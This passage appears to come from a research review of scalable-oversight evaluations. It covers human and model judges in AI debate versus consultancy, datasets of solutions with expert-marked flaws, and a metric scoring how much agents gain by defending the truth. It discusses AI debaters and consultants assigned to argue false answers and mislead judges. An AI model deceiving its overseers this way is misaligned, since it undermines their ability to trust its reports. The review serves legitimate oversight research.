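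The ten-point difference in final accuracy is statistically significant, but it overstates debate's advantage. The debate judges started almost two points higher. More importantly, Rahman and colleagues chose 51 people who had already done the consultancy sessions, engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges had practice and were probably more careful than average. The rise from 63.2% to 70.1% is more reliable evidence because it compares the same people before and after, though less careful judges might have gained less.

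### Each judge as their own control

Asking judges for an answer before the debate can partly replace hiding the passage, as is done with QuALITY, because it lets researchers separate what judges learn from the debate from what they already believed. Judges' initial accuracy no longer has to be near chance, since researchers credit the debate only with the change. Researchers can also count the judges who abandoned a correct answer because of the debate.

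*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* applies this method to subjects on which most people have only weak opinions. Its 100 items cover ten scientific and technological developments, including mirror molecules, supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Each item pairs a true statement with a false one of similar length and detail. In one pair, the true statement is that the computer Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022, and the false one is that Frontier was the first public petascale machine, which would make it a thousand times slower. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair for three rounds, and the researchers hid no source from the judge.

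The study collected 507 human judgements in five experiments, but its main result comes from 92 people who each judged one debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among 80 people who questioned a consultant instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect. The debate group started below chance and ten points behind the consultancy group, and people who guess badly once tend to do better if they guess again, with or without a debate. People in two other experiments also read a debate and answered again before discussing it with anyone. Adding them gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of these, 58 switched to the right answer and 25 switched away from it, a difference that is very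 unlikely to be due to chance.

Even so, these judges were wrong about four times in ten. Khan and colleagues' human judges reached 88% accuracy on QuALITY, where they could rely on verified quotations. Here the judges had to choose between two confident accounts with nothing to check them against, which may explain much of the difference.

The items are also less reliable than QuALITY's. The researchers wrote the statements from sources such as NASA's website, but no subject expert checked them. One false statement is that NASA designed the James Webb Space Telescope in 2023, more than a year after its launch, so a judge who remembered the launch could reject it without reading the debate.

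### Judges that know the facts already

The same debates gave mixed results when language models judged them. The last column below shows the net share of initial errors that the debate removed, calculated as (after − before) / (100 − before). This measure resembles the gap recovered, but uses 100% in place of with-passage accuracy.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
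| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | −11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −43% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −90% |

GPT-5.2 gained under six points as a judge, but it started at 85% and could have gained at most 15, while people started at 41% and could have gained 59. Relative to the room available, its gain was larger than the human one. However, the model judged nearly every item twice, with the debaters' order swapped, so its net gain of 11 verdicts amounts to only five or six items. There is little doubt about Gemma's collapse, but GPT-5.2's improvement was barely significant (p = 0.044), and Claude Sonnet 4's decline narrowly missed significance (p = 0.068).

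*Humans Correct Their Judgments* attributes the high starting scores to training data, which very likely contained the facts behind the true statements. Asking first reveals this knowledge but doesn't remove it. Like the no-passage control, asking first also misses facts that the model recalls only when an argument mentions them.

The researchers tried to leave room for accuracy to improve by instructing the judge models to hold a belief about each topic, true for half of them and false for the other half. This brought average accuracy down to about 50%. When assigned the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after a debate, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the prompt told the model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. If the model still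 has the correct facts, its answer depends partly on how long it stays in character, which isn't true of a person who is simply mistaken.

Rahman and colleagues also used role-play, giving GPT-4o the backgrounds and opinions of their human judges. It scored 78.5% after a debate, compared with 69.8% without a role and 70.1% for people. They suggest that such judges could help supervise advanced models. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so the judge was no weaker than the system it supervised. CheckCOVID's claims and labels had also been public for about a year when GPT-4o came out. In their second test, on climate claims, a judge who called everything true would score 80%, because 146 of the claims are true and 37 are false.

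Public claims are therefore a poor test for model judges and will get worse, since both teams have put their data online. They remain useful with human judges, because most people will never read the datasets and researchers can check with one question whether a participant already knows the answer.

### Solutions with marked mistakes

A correct verdict doesn't show that the judge had a good reason for it. If a critic attacks every solution, as some did in the mathematics experiments, a judge who believes the critic will be right about every flawed solution, even if neither of them has found the flaw.

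Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, assembled five datasets that record what the flaw is. They made each one differently:

- For science, they used 191 questions from GPQA. Experts, most of them with doctorates, checked a correct step-by-step solution. They also reviewed a wrong solution drafted by GPT-4, usually rewriting it so that it could fool a non-expert with internet access, and noted the first wrong step.
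- For mathematics and related subjects, GPT-4 inserted errors into 95 expert-written solutions, and the team checked and corrected the results.
- For medicine, clinicians assessed GPT-4's own answers to 319 exam questions, 80% of which it had got wrong.
- For programming, the team paired 648 problems with working or faulty programs, and with arguments for and against each program. Running the programs confirmed the bugs that GPT-4 had inserted, and two programmers reviewed the arguments.
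- The last dataset has arguments about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a formal grammar. At least two experts assessed every sentence.

Researchers can use these annotations to score whether a model can tell correct solutions from flawed ones and, separately, whether it can name the error that the experts found. The table gives the best results from the updated version of the study by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), whose strongest models were o3 and Claude Opus 4. In the table, F1 measures how well the model recognised correct solutions or sentences.

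| Material | Telling correct from flawed (F1), best model | Naming the error, best model | Naming the error, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Science | 0.80 | 69% | not measured |
| Mathematics | 0.87 | 87% | not measured |
| Arguments about programs | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Law | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
| Lojban | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

Models that were similarly good at spotting flawed solutions could differ widely in how well they explained the flaws. On the science questions, GPT-4o spotted flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at saying why they were flawed. The hardest items were arguments that reached the right verdict on a program through faulty reasoning. The best model identified the fault in 40% of these, and human programmers in 26%.

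For debate, the annotations could help explain a failure. If judges become less accurate on harder questions, they may just find the arguments difficult to follow, or the debaters on both sides may have turned to false arguments because the truth no longer helps them win. Recchia and colleagues point out that accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases, and the second is much more worrying because it would mean debate had stopped rewarding honesty. If the error is marked, researchers can check whether the honest debater pointed to the real flaw and whether the judge relied on it.

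The scores are only as reliable as the method for judging whether two descriptions refer to the same error. Recchia and colleagues used a Claude model for this, and they acknowledge that it may favour certain styles of explanation. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether models notice flaws planted in machine-learning study designs, applies a stricter rule, counting a critique only if it identifies the altered part of the design, the change made to it and why the change is harmful.

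Expert labels are also uncertain when questions are this hard. On 97 of the 319 medical questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, and the team set those questions aside as unreliable. The experts' 34% in the table comes from comparing one clinician's description with another's, so it partly measures disagreement between doctors.

These datasets are already close to saturated for strong models. In 2025, Lojban was the only subject in which every tested model was clearly below the experts. In the 2026 results, o3 identified 86.6% of the Lojban errors and the experts identified 86.7%. The datasets can still be used for experiments with a weaker judge such as Llama 3.3 70B, which was the worst model on several tasks.

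Most of the questions come from public benchmarks or textbooks, so a judge may remember the answers, but remembering an answer helps less with naming the error. Contamination therefore affects the second score less, at least until models train on the annotations, which are also public.

*FLAWS* (2025) offers a cheaper source of new material. It used language models to insert errors into papers from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, producing 713 paper-error pairs. Researchers could repeat this with each year's papers. However, the original papers are public, so a later model might recognise an altered passage because it was trained on the original.

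### Scoring the debaters instead of the judge

Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure for comparing oversight methods. Their example is OpenTrust, a method in which an AI system chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer to school mathematics problems more than 90% of the time, so the judge would be over 90% accurate. But the judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the method involves no oversight.

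They propose measuring how much better an agent does by defending the truth. For each question, the agent argues for the true answer in one session and for the false answer in another:

agent score difference = log p₁ − log p₂

p₁ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the agent argues for it, and p₂ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the agent argues for that instead. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, so the agent does better by arguing for the true answer. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is 0.

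Sudhir and colleagues think the earlier experiments do not generalize to other methods because accuracy under consultancy depends on how often the consultant tells the truth. Researchers either fix that rate at 50%, which makes consultancy a weak baseline, or let the model choose, which credits consultancy with the honesty of today's models. This problem doesn't arise in a debate where two identical debaters speak at the same time. The judge sees the same transcript whichever side the agent is on, so p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the new measure depends only on how strongly the judge believes the true answer.

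The new measure differs less from earlier ones than this suggests. For their own results, Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which are based on squared errors, and their formula then simplifies to 2(p₁ − p₂). If an agent defends each answer half the time, the judge's average belief in the truth is ½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2, so the two measures must rank methods in the same order. Earlier comparisons with randomly assigned consultants are therefore still fairly reliable. The new measure matters most when agents choose their own side.

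Their trial used 100 problems from GSM8K, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models as agents. Some agents had a calculator, which the judge lacked. The highest possible score is 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Consultancy was far worse than no help, apparently because the judge was easier to mislead when it could question the consultant. Debate was the best method, but its lead over the unaided judge corresponds to a rise in average belief in the truth from about 81% to 85%. Like the model judges of scientific claims, the judge already knew most of the answers. The calculators probably added little to the gap, because the prompt for writing false answers asked for conceptual mistakes and discouraged arithmetic slips.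 The results also depend on the assumption that a model told to defend a falsehood behaves like one really trying to deceive.

### Cost and durability

The score difference can be calculated on any questions with known answers, so its entry below describes the trial on school mathematics.

| | Disputed claims | Solutions with marked errors | Score difference on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of truth | Scientific articles and other reliable sources | Expert annotations, and tests for programs | Published answers |
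| Gap | Knowledge, plus hidden sources for COVID-19 claims | Skill at finding errors | Stronger models, some with calculators |
| Main cost | Recruiting and paying judges | Expert time | Running the models |
| Saturation | Severe for model judges, slight for people | Severe for strong models, less for weaker judges | Severe |
| Contamination | Severe for model judges, slight for people | Answers exposed, error descriptions less so | Severe |

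Rahman and colleagues spent $1,973 on their survey, or about $29 for each of the 68 judges they chose, before paying for any judging. Their 896 sessions then took about 164 hours of the judges' time. Expert annotation takes longer. For *FindTheFlaws*, two clinicians each spent a median of 29 minutes per medical question, or roughly 300 hours in total and 1.4 hours for each question the team considered reliable. Researchers pay for annotations only once, but the annotations lose value as models improve or train on them. Claims can stay useful for longer with human judges, although each new experiment needs people who have not seen the answers.
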